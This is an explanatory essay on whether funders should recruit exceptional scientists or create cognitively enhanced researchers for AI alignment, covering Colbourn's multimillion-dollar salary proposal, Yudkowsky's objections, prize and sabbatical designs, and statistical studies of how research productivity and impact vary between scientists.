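# Recruiting exceptional researchers or creating enhanced ones for AI alignment

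## The two routes and the terms of the comparison

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than the people who build them, pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) similarly defines alignment in its glossary as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work leans towards behaviour.

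*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), one mathematician's invitation to others, describes a familiar failure. A company wants its content recommender to benefit users, but it never defines "benefit" and measures success by the time people spend on the platform. Posts that leave users angry or anxious then score well because they hold attention. Alignment researchers try to close such gaps between the intended goal and the measured one. They also try to find out what a system has learned in training, since engineers can often follow a model's thinking only by reading the text it writes while it reasons. The work gets harder as systems become more capable, because people cannot reliably judge a plan or a program that they cannot follow.

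Some of the people most worried about AI alignment think the field has too few exceptional researchers, and they have proposed two ways to get more, recruiting people who already have exceptional ability and creating researchers with enhanced ability.

The recruiting route means paying or persuading exceptional people who are already alive to do alignment research. In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) suggested paying about $5 million for a year's work by winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, Nobel laureates, champion programmers, or anyone whom leading alignment researchers would pick for a dream team. These candidates already have track records that recruiters can inspect.

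The creating route means funding technologies that would produce people with greater cognitive ability or increase it in adults. One candidate is choosing among embryos by their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first alignment organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they had found the secret of making gold or only believed they had. They think people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch their own rationalisations and expect to succeed only when they were going to. Such people, they argue, would also come "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives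 as everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they accept that worries about a power grab by an enhanced group are reasonable. The money would pay for laboratory work first and produce researchers later, if at all, but it might produce somebody abler than anyone now living, which recruiting cannot do.

### Whether a few people can matter more than many

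Both routes depend on the assumption that a few people could change the outcome. Colbourn defends this assumption by contrasting alignment with climate change. A lone genius might invent a new energy source, but many people would still have to build and install it. An alignment solution might need only a small group to accept a proof and one developer to use it in the first system powerful enough to matter.

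That claim is as much about what kind of problem alignment is as about people. If alignment depends on one or two insights, the best researcher in a group determines the result, and a hundred good ones cannot replace her. If it consists of thousands of separate jobs, the result depends on the total amount of competent work, and a funder should hire widely.

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, supports the view that the work consists of thousands of jobs. He argues that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, so humans must keep steering AI in every industry, and that this will take more skilled people than the world has. His argument concerns controlling AI once it is in use, not working out how to build a trustworthy system, so he and Colbourn could both be right. But the published research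 agendas also give his view some support. The Singapore report divides safety research into risk assessment, development, control after deployment and the resilience of society, on the principle that several imperfect layers protect better than one, and little of that work looks like a proof that a single researcher could find.

One participant took an intermediate position in *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointing out that institutions routinely let a few people with good strategic judgement direct many who have only technical skill. On that view, the few matter because of what they get others to do. This was a reply to a more pessimistic participant, who argued that as more people enter AI safety, the average newcomer understands the strategic situation less well, and that even the early entrants did not understand it well enough.

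### Scarce ability, scarce attention, scarce direction

The claim that alignment is short of talent can mean that nobody is able enough, that able people are busy elsewhere, or that nobody knows what to ask them to do. Writers often switch between these meanings, although the remedies differ.

The creating route rests on the view that ability is scarce, meaning that too few living people, perhaps none, could solve the problem however long they tried. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders on the same website as the book's supplement, says that alignment is probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could get right "on the first critical try". If so, recruiting more people would only add to the number who fail. The main evidence for this view is that researchers have made little progress, but progress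 would also be slow if the ablest people had hardly tried.

Attention is scarce if people who could do the work exist but spend their time on something else. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He making this complaint about his own profession. He argues that mathematicians have unusual leverage because many unsolved safety problems are mathematical and AI companies draw heavily on universities for staff. Yet he says they cope with heavy subjects by "focusing our enormous powers of attention on enticing little puzzles". In the post that opened the LessWrong discussion, a mathematician writes that senior colleagues are leaving for OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of extinction. Recruiting is most promising when attention is scarce, since an offer or a conversation might be enough to change what people work on.

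Direction is scarce if nobody can tell able and willing newcomers which problems to work on. Yudkowsky raised this objection to the recruiting route in a passage that Colbourn reproduces. He wrote that geniuses from fields where good and bad results are easy to tell apart would probably not know where the real difficulties lie, and that their funders could not tell good work from bad either. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then moved into AI safety, gives a similar diagnosis but sounds less discouraged. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that "we don't have the right ideas yet" and that mathematicians are comfortable in that position.

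Levine is trying to supply direction with a public collection of open problems sorted by mathematical field. One of them concerns two programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that two FairBots cooperate, although they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. A real program can search only proofs up to some length *k*. The open problem, which a logician could start on immediately, is to find how large *k* must be to guarantee that two copies cooperate.

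It is much harder to judge whether the answer would make any actual AI system safer, and direction consists of making that judgement. Participants in the LessWrong discussion recalled that MIRI tried to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians in about 2012 to 2014, and later mostly gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. One of them, who now wants more research on human intelligence amplification, concluded that pointing people at the parts that matter does not work. Another finds many of the problems either intractable or ill-defined, and thinks the hard part is making them precise while keeping them relevant to AI.

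The hiring evidence fits a shortage of people who can direct research better than a general shortage of clever people. MATS Research, an organisation that trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. The most essential skill, and the hardest to find, was "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, finds the same imbalance in technical research. Both sources record what existing organisations lack for the research they already do. They cannot show whether that research addresses the right problems. They are also unlikely to reveal a need for researchers more capable than anyone now alive, because organisations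 would be unlikely to advertise for them.

All three shortages could exist at once, but each would lead to a different result. Suppose a prize-winning mathematician spends a year on alignment with good colleagues. If the shortage was of attention, she should produce useful work quickly. If it was of direction, she will solve the problems that others pose but stall when she has to choose her own. If it was of ability, she will get nowhere on the central problem even with good guidance.

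### Terms for measuring people and their effects

A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely values spread around their average. IQ scales put the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so a score of 130 is two SDs above average. A *percentile* is the percentage of a group that falls below a given value. About 98% of people score below 130, so that score is at about the 98th percentile.

IQ scores follow a bell curve, so high scores quickly become rare. About one person in 740 is more than three SDs above average, and about one in 31,600 is more than four. Colbourn once described his targets as people at a one-in-a-million level or above. That would be roughly 4.75 SDs above average, or some 8,000 people alive today, although no test measures reliably at that level. The same arithmetic explains much of the appeal of creating enhanced researchers. If a population's average rose by one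 SD, people above the old four-SD mark would become more than forty times as common.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when a few cases hold a large share of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, since one billionaire in a stadium may own more than everyone else there combined. Height does not, since the tallest person there adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height. Test designers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve, so we can't tell from the scores whether scientific achievement is distributed more like height or more like wealth.

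*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a person or a grant and what would have happened without it. If Tsimerman's new institute solves a problem in June that another group would have solved in July, its counterfactual impact is having the solution a month earlier. Impact also depends on where a recruit would otherwise have gone. A mathematician who leaves number theory for alignment adds one alignment researcher, but one who leaves a capabilities job also slows capabilities research, unless the company finds an equally good replacement. Impact can also be negative. One significant risk Colbourn lists for his own plan is that his recruits would end up speeding up capabilities research.

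### The questions on which the routes differ

A funder choosing between the routes needs to know how many people each would yield, how likely those people are to work on alignment, how well they would do it, what they would cost and when they would start. The first three factors multiply, so a very low figure for any one of them leads to a poor result, however good the other two are. As an invented example, if a funder approaches 200 people, one in ten accepts and one in five of those does important work, the programme yields four important researchers.

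| | Recruiting route | Creating route |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | Limited by the number of exceptional people alive and by how well a funder can spot them | None at first; later, as many as the technology reaches |
| How likely to work on alignment | The funder can ask before paying | Enhanced adults can volunteer; nobody can commit a child to a career |
| How well they do it | They have a record, but in another field | Possibly better than anyone now living, with no record at all |
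| What they cost | Pay, and whatever their old work was worth | Research and trials, then upbringing or treatment; society shares the benefits |
| When they start | Within months of accepting | After years at best, and after decades if the method begins with embryos |

The routes differ most in timing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement could not win a six-year race against AI companies. Their plan needs many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work, so frontier AI development would have to halt first. Colbourn's proposal was much faster, but by the time he published it in March 2023, he too had come to think that a worldwide moratorium was more urgent.

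### The setting in December 2026

Exceptional people are now choosing what to work on as AI takes on more research. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computing problems are hard even to approximate (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI systems also do a growing share of research and engineering inside AI companies, where some teams told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Before the Riemann proof, three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics. Nearly 70%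 had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI was weakening their motivation to do research (DeepTech, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026).

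## Proposals to offer leading scientists millions of dollars

For most of a decade, people on internet forums suggested paying famous scientists to work on alignment, but nobody set out a full scheme. The earliest example Colbourn lists is a 2014 LessWrong comment. He wrote his own document between November 2021 and November 2022, at one point calling it "Megastar Salaries for AI Alignment work". He revised it in discussion with people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

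### What Colbourn proposed, and why he shelved it

Colbourn treated his $5 million for a year as a starting offer. A contract could be as short as three months, the sum could in principle reach $1 billion, and candidates could propose their own figure. Employers might also want payment, so for Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he imagined $10 million for Tao and $5 million for the university.

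Instead of taking applications, a panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted who were otherwise unlikely to work on the problem. The candidates would first come to a two-week retreat, with their families if they liked, and spend one week on assigned reading and the other in seminars and at dinners with alignment researchers. The program would then offer anyone who showed real interest a longer, mostly remote sabbatical, while their university kept their job open. Fellows would not have to publish. They would report in confidence to a committee, partly because some results might help people building dangerous systems.

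Colbourn thought that who made the offer mattered as much as the money. He wanted it to come from an established research centre on AI risk, backed by a university such as Berkeley, Oxford or Cambridge. If a lone crypto millionaire made it, scientists might take him for a crackpot and think less of the whole field.

Colbourn was about to publish when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. He felt it was the wrong moment to propose spending so much. By the time he published, on 30 March 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him the plan would probably come too late to be the best option. He had also run out of people to ask. In a later comment, he wrote that staff at the large funders knew of the idea but none was keen enough to try even the retreat, and he guessed they were worried about the downside. He still called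 it the best idea in AI safety for 2022, but for 2024 he chose the campaign to pause AI.

### The argument and Yudkowsky's objections

The scheme works only if funders can identify and recruit the best people, those people's ability carries over to alignment, and they can learn the field quickly. The cost must also be small compared with the stakes.

Colbourn suggests using medals, world rankings and competition results to identify exceptional people. He accepts that luck plays a part in any record, and that the best person in one field is rarely the best in another. Michael Jordan, for example, never became a top baseball player. But the candidate with the best record is still the best guess, because a funder has no way of knowing which of the others is better. Prizewinners may be too old to adapt to a new way of thinking, so he also suggests approaching the graduate students of prizewinners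 who take very few students.

Yudkowsky's view of the field gives reason to doubt that the panel would choose scientists better than a list of medals, as intended. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that AI safety researchers could not recognise real progress if it happened, and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. If he is right, a panel of those researchers would have little besides medals to judge candidates by.

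Yudkowsky and Colbourn also disagree about whether money can persuade leading scientists to work on alignment. In June 2022 P., an anonymous LessWrong user, quoted a comment in which Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky suggested approaching Tao, his advisers told him that you cannot pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that he and his colleagues had "extensively verified" that paying university professors to do so does not work particularly well. He was reporting advice about Tao rather than the result of an offer, and P. knew of nobody who had made one.

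Colbourn replies that people who say money does not motivate them are usually thinking of spending it on themselves. A mathematician who wants to see more good mathematics could use $5 million to fund scholarships or start an institute. He notes that some mathematicians have left universities for hedge funds, although the four Fields medallists recruited by the Chinese technology company Huawei stayed close to their earlier research.

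P. drafted an email to Tao and asked other users to criticise it. Several thought it pushy. One reader with a mathematical background said that Tao already ignores a stream of cranks who tell him how to spend his time, and that academics who took AI risk seriously would make better messengers. Another warned that each clumsy approach would leave less patience for a later, better one. P. then heard that somebody with a much better chance was going to contact Tao, and turned to other candidates. The discussion supports Colbourn's view that the host matters and suggests that a badly made offer could be worse than none.

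Yudkowsky's main objection is that the scientists' ability would not carry over to alignment. He argues that genius is easy to recognise only in fields where people soon find out whether a result is good, and that someone who excels there may do less well where feedback is slow or absent. Such people also chose a field where their talent would show, which may not have been where humanity most needed it. The ability to see the real difficulties in alignment is also rare, in his view, so any particular genius probably lacks it. He also thought funders could judge the work only if he supervised them and evaluated everything himself, which he did not have the stamina to do.

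Colbourn quotes this passage but stops just before Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have better odds of making a core contribution than "a random bloke off the street", especially if they are still in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. Yudkowsky would also have somewhat more hope, though not much, if funders separated credible promises to pay well for completed good work from advance payments to people who might produce some. He does not object to scientists changing fields, but he doubts that money would attract the right ones. In his picture of a world that survives, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made progress there.

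Colbourn replies that Yudkowsky may be right but that somebody should find out by trying, and he offers a significant share of his own wealth towards the attempt. Trying is a reasonable way to learn whether money can persuade such scientists to work on alignment, because they will either accept the offer or decline it. It is a less convincing way to learn whether their work would be good. If nobody can tell good alignment work from bad, a funder could pay twenty geniuses for a year and still not know whether the experiment had succeeded. The best available signs would be indirect, such as whether the fellows stayed after the money ran out and whether experienced researchers took up their ideas.

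Colbourn's case for quick entry has a similar weakness. He suggests that a week with the core readings of an introductory course might be enough, because the field is young and has no settled framework, and newcomers might see what others have missed. But without a settled framework, there is also no settled way to show a newcomer that an idea is bad. In number theory, it takes years to reach the frontier, but mathematicians there can check whether a proof is correct. Colbourn expects some of the resulting research to be clever but irrelevant, and thinks it is worth tolerating for the sake of the rest.

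Paying a fellow $5 million for a working year of 2,000 hours comes to $2,500 an hour. Colbourn agrees that this is a lot, but he considers it the price of the best thinking available, applied to the highest stakes. Whether the cost is justified also depends on how likely the other four premises are to hold. If, for example, each independently had an even chance of being true, all four would hold one time in sixteen, and a programme that spends $100 million on twenty fellows would cost an average of $1.6 billion per success. That would still seem cheap to someone who thinks alignment decides whether humanity survives, but not to someone who thinks a hundred good researchers would do more with the $100 million.

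### The "Have you tried hiring people?" debate

While Colbourn was writing, others were asking why alignment organisations did not simply pay more. *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a 2022 LessWrong post, collects an argument from the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The argument began with a reader who had heard that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, had $46 billion and did not know where to spend it. The post concluded that if too few qualified people were applying for jobs, employers should raise salaries until enough did.

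Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI progress, replied that money buys some kinds of work much better than others. An employer that wants to raise a measurable number can pay people to do it and hardly needs to supervise them. But when somebody has to read a long report, check its facts and hear the author's case for why it matters, each new hire takes up the time of experts, who are already scarce. He also thought that money motivated people surprisingly little. If six-figure salaries were enough, he argued, strangers who thought AI risk was science fiction would be sending MIRI useful proofs and asking for a job, and he had never heard of anyone doing so.

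Other commenters found a simpler explanation on MIRI's careers page, which recommended that would-be research fellows attend a workshop, go to several meetings of a local group and post original ideas on a forum before applying. One commenter spent ten minutes searching for the next workshop and found only a list of old ones, the latest from 2018. He worked out that the local group nearest Tao's office was a six-hour drive away. He suggested hiring an executive search firm for $50,000 to $100,000 per recruit, which he called a rounding error beside the sums supposedly available.

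The critics were right that a shortage of applicants is weak evidence about pay when the employer has made applying so hard. In 2022 nobody in the argument could point to a serious, well-advertised offer that top scientists had turned down. When one commenter suggested paying Tao $500,000 to spend half of each year on alignment, Kokotajlo answered only that people had proposed this many times.

His point about measurement is harder to answer. The best attempt came from a commenter who proposed having researchers produce a large amount of work, sending a random sample to expert reviewers, and paying everyone according to how well the sample did. That would reduce the number of reviews, but it would still need reviewers who can recognize good alignment research.

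### Hassabis's plan to assemble scientists later

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had his own plan to recruit Tao shortly before AGI. On *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he described this period as a "gray zone" in which developers would stop pushing performance, analyse their systems in minute detail and perhaps prove things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to work on the problem at that point, a gathering he called "Avengers assembled". He had already told Tao that the problem was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. He did not mention pay, relying instead on the problem's urgency and his own standing.

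Colbourn liked the plan but not the wait. He doubted there would be a clear enough signal that the grey zone had begun, and wanted at least a short retreat immediately. P. drafted a second email, to Hassabis, with another objection: if DeepMind paused to study its systems while its rivals kept going, the rivals would get there first, so the theoretical work had to start early.

*Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on a later episode, records that Hassabis still favoured a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, for the final few years before AGI. In a July 2026 essay, he suggested that those years may have come. He called for urgent action in a "precious window before AGI arrives", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

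Hassabis has recently worked on AI oversight. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that his July essay proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks. In August he stepped down as chief executive in a restructuring that followed model delays and senior departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in 凤凰网科技's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), reported that in his last weeks as chief executive he had discussed an independent safety body with American officials and the heads of other AI companies. Under his July plan, federal agencies and national laboratories would help AI companies test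 models and certify those that met the standard. That work needs skilled evaluators, whereas the job he had in mind for Tao was to prove what a system can and cannot do.

### Salaries, sabbaticals, prizes and problems

Most of these proposals come down to four designs, and each requires the funder to judge something different.

| Design | What the funder gets | What the funder must be able to verify |
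|---|---|---|
| Salary | A year or so of full-time work | That unfinished work is good and aims at the part of the problem that matters |
| Sabbatical after a retreat | Two weeks of attention, then longer from those who want to stay | That a candidate understands the problem and cares about it |
| Prize | A finished solution | That an entry meets a standard announced in advance |
| Well-posed problems | The curiosity of people who like hard problems | That a solution would matter, before anyone has one |

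A salary buys the most time, but it is also the biggest commitment for the funder, who has to pay before there is any work to judge. Colbourn's retreat is a smaller commitment, because a funder can learn in two weeks whether a mathematician is interested. Colbourn would also ask for a rough research plan before the main fellowship, to screen out people who only want easy money. Yudkowsky would not accept that as a test of ability. In his essay for MIRI, he insists that the real test is whether someone could have written his list unprompted, and that reading it and agreeing with it does not make anyone a core alignment researcher.

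A prize lets the funder pay only after seeing results, but someone must first define the problem. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied the idea of a very large alignment prize in autumn 2022. One junior researcher spent about 16 hours on the study, so its numbers are rough. The study concluded that winners must be able to show clearly that they have won, and that outsiders will not spend months on a contest judged by the personal preferences of five alignment researchers. Its examples of suitable problems included reverse-engineering every part of a mid-sized image-recognition network. It found no agreement among alignment researchers on which problems were worth such a large prize.

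The study estimated the cost by comparison with the Millennium Prizes, which have been offered since 2000 for solving seven famous mathematical problems. It guessed that those problems had drawn 7 million hours of work, and that a reasonably successful alignment prize might draw a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize about $570 if it attracted just as much work. The comparison overstates how much work prize money attracts. Each Millennium Prize is only $1 million, so the guess implies an hour of work for every dollar offered, and mathematicians were working on these problems long before the prizes existed. The study later questioned the comparison because so much of the prizes' appeal is prestige. It also noted that a salary secures nearly full-time work, while a prize may get ten hours of someone's spare time.

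*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, another LessWrong post, proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with a further $100 million for any solution that alignment researchers could not refute. The author expected them all to fail and hoped the failure would persuade them that the problem was real. A funder would then only need to measure whether they had changed their minds, which it could do by surveying them before and after.

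Readers doubted that it would go so smoothly. One predicted that a thousand researchers would each believe they had solved alignment, without understanding why it was supposed to be hard. Another recalled that Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had never agreed on whether one of Christiano's proposals was promising. If two such experts could not agree, a losing entrant would have little reason to accept a panel's verdict. One reader suggested appointing judges whose majority vote would be final, and having them discuss research directions with entrants throughout the three months. This reader also preferred to start with about 50 influential researchers and do it well.

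Attracting researchers with well-posed problems may take hardly any money. Colbourn calls this approach "nerd-sniping", which means giving clever people a puzzle they cannot leave alone, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said that it was what he would need. One of Colbourn's examples is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. Choosing the problem takes expertise that few people have. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that between zero and five people were seriously comparing alignment research agendas to see which mattered most.

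Colbourn also suggested paying $5 million for a year's work on a well-specified part of the problem and another $5 million for solving it. In 2022 that looked like a way to get a great mathematician's full attention and a result that anyone could check. Since then AI systems have begun to prove famous conjectures, so a funder who can state an alignment problem that precisely might be able to get the answer from an AI system. The recruits would then be most useful for deciding which problems to state, but Yudkowsky expected them to be bad at that.

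## How much researchers differ in output and impact

One of Colbourn's $5 million fellows would cost as much as five good researchers at $1 million each, so the fellow would have to contribute as much as all five. Scientific careers differ by that much and more, but a funder also needs to know how much of the difference comes from the researchers and how much of it anyone could have predicted.

### Lotka's law and Shockley's hurdles

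The statistician Alfred Lotka made the best-known early count in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). He plotted how many physicists and chemists had published one paper, two papers and so on, using logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 2 (2.021 for the physicists and 1.888 for the chemists). According to *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004), the number of authors with *n* papers is about 1/*n*ᵃ of the number with one, where *a* is often nearly 2. If *a* is 2, then for every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

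The law does not determine how much of science comes from the most prolific people. The 100 authors with one paper contribute 100 papers between them, the 25 with two contribute 50, and the one with ten contributes 10. The total across all groups is 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the top authors' share depends on where the law stops holding. Lotka could not determine that point from his data, because he fitted his lines to only the first 17 points for the physicists and the first 30 for the chemists. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) criticise him for leaving out so much of the data on the most productive authors, and add that modern statisticians consider fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot, as he did, an unreliable way to identify this kind of law.

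William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain why the gaps are so wide. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others, and suggested that a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles to publish anything. A later commentary, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, lists eight hurdles taken from Shockley: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal wants. Shockley later promoted eugenics, and the commentary traces those views to this paper, but the hurdle model does not depend on them.

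Suppose a scientist's output *P* is the product of eight factors, one for each hurdle. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

*P* = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈

log *P* = log *F*₁ + log *F*₂ + … + log *F*₈

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, as long as none of them dominates. The logarithm of output should therefore roughly follow a bell curve, which means output itself is roughly *lognormal*. Under this model, someone 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight hurdles would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If a single ability helps with several hurdles, the factors rise and fall together, which widens the gaps between people further.

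How unequal a lognormal distribution is depends only on the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, or log-SD. The 99th percentile of a bell curve lies 2.33 SDs above the middle, so with a log-SD of 1, a person at the 99th percentile produces e^2.33, or about 10, times as much as the median person. To find the top 1%'s share of total output, we weight each person by their output. This shifts the bell curve of logarithms up by a number of SDs equal to the log-SD, here 1, so the cut-off for the top 1% lies 1.33 SDs above the new middle. About 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the top 1% produce about 9% of the total. With a log-SD of 1.5, the 99th percentile is about 33 times the median and the top 1% produce about 20% of the total.

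### How the choice of measure affects the skew

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, found that a power law, the family of curves to which Lotka's law belongs, fitted researchers' output better than a bell curve in all 54 fields they examined. Personnel researchers had long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. The study covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. For the 490,185 researchers, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted articles in the top five journals of each field between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, a bell curve predicted about 35 authors with ten or more articles, but there were 460.

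A bell curve was never likely to fit well in this test, because everyone in the sample had published at least one article. In agriculture, the average was 1.9 articles and the SD was 2.5, and a bell curve with those values would have more than a fifth of authors publishing fewer than zero articles.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argue in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that large departures from the bell curve are often artifacts of how researchers measure performance. They list seven conditions for a fair test, including that a measure reflect behaviour and cover the full range of both performers and performance. A count of articles in five top journals, for example, leaves out everyone who published only elsewhere. When they used measures that came closer to meeting these conditions, with data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, a bell curve fitted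 better. Aguinis later moved to a finer classification with Joo and Bradley. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* sorts output distributions into four types, including the lognormal, and links each to a different process that could generate it.

A funder who wants alignment solved cares about results, and results may well be as skewed as O'Boyle and Aguinis found. But the criticism still matters, because skewed results do not imply equally skewed skill. A runner can win the gold medal by a hundredth of a second, and a top journal can accept one paper while rejecting another that is almost as good.

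### Separating the scientist from luck

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the most useful attempt to separate a scientist's ability from luck. It studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals for at least 20 years. It measured each paper by its citations ten years after publication and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

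Most physicists publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career. But when Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, they got the same age pattern. The number of papers written at each age is therefore enough to explain it. That weakens the case for avoiding older prizewinners, at least while they stay in their own field.

If timing is random, success might be a lottery in which productive scientists simply hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea and rejected it, because some physicists collected many more citations per paper than others who had published just as much. They proposed a simple alternative:

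citations to a paper = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the luck of the particular project, drawn separately for each paper from the same distribution for all scientists. *Q* is specific to each scientist and stays constant. *p*, *Q* and the number of papers in a career are all lognormally distributed. The variances of their logarithms are 0.93 for *p*, 0.21 for *Q* and 0.33 for the number of papers.

These figures imply that luck accounts for 82% of the variance in (log) citations to a single paper and *Q* for only 18%. One famous paper is therefore weak evidence about its author. If a randomly chosen paper has 12 times the median citations, which puts it at the edge of the top 1%, the best guess is that its author's *Q* is about 1.6 times the median. Over twenty papers, most of the luck averages out, and *Q* accounts for about 82% of the variance in average (log) citations.

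A physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. The gap is much wider for exceptional papers. A result that the median physicist would produce once in 10,000 papers would be about 45 times as common in the work of the physicist at the 99th percentile. This assumes that the lognormal distribution holds that far into the tail, and Sinatra and colleagues did not test it against other heavy-tailed distributions.

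Physicists with a higher *Q* also tend to publish slightly more. Combining the two factors gives a log-SD of about 0.85 for career citations, so by the formula above, the top 1% of physicists receive about 7% of all citations. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on performance, Daniel and Todd simulated millions of careers with the same model and got 7.2%.

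*Q* also has some predictive value. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers each, and in 95% of them *Q* changed no more than chance would explain. Ranking physicists by *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers did worst. Forecasts for individuals were less reliable. The model used a physicist's first 20 papers to forecast their *h-index*, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. After 40 papers, the true value was within two SDs of the forecast for 71% of physicists, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate.

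Sinatra and colleagues describe *Q* as ability, but they say they don't know how far it depends on a scientist's education, institution, gender or subfield, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected such things. Leaving out any one collaborator changes *Q* little, but a good department might raise it for as long as the scientist stays there. The sample also omits people who left physics after a few papers. *Q* may not be quite constant, either. Daniel and Todd point to later work by Liu and colleagues, who found "hot streaks", in which a scientist's best papers cluster together.

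### Differences in hindsight and differences in advance

In Daniel and Todd's review, the share of the total that goes to the top 1% varies widely between kinds of work. The top 1% account for more than 80% of founders' equity among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator. They receive 26% of citations among scientists with above-average citations to their papers in *Nature*, after splitting the credit between co-authors. Among Sinatra's physicists, they receive 7% of citations and write 4% of papers. That share of papers is close to the roughly 3.7% of output that the top 1% would produce under a bell curve fitted to jobs such as cooking.

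A funder therefore learns very little from the label "heavy-tailed". A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the forum version of the review, pointed out that the top 1% have a smaller share of the total in some lognormal distributions than in the upper half of a bell curve. For example, their share is 3.4% in a lognormal with a log-SD of 0.5, compared with 3.6% in the upper half of a bell curve.

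These shares measure differences after the fact, but a funder has to choose beforehand. Daniel and Todd give the example of a lottery, where results are extremely unequal although nobody can predict who will win. They stress that results can be unequal even when the predictions for each person are very similar, and that most arguments for seeking out stars are too quick to infer from unequal results that stars can be identified in advance.

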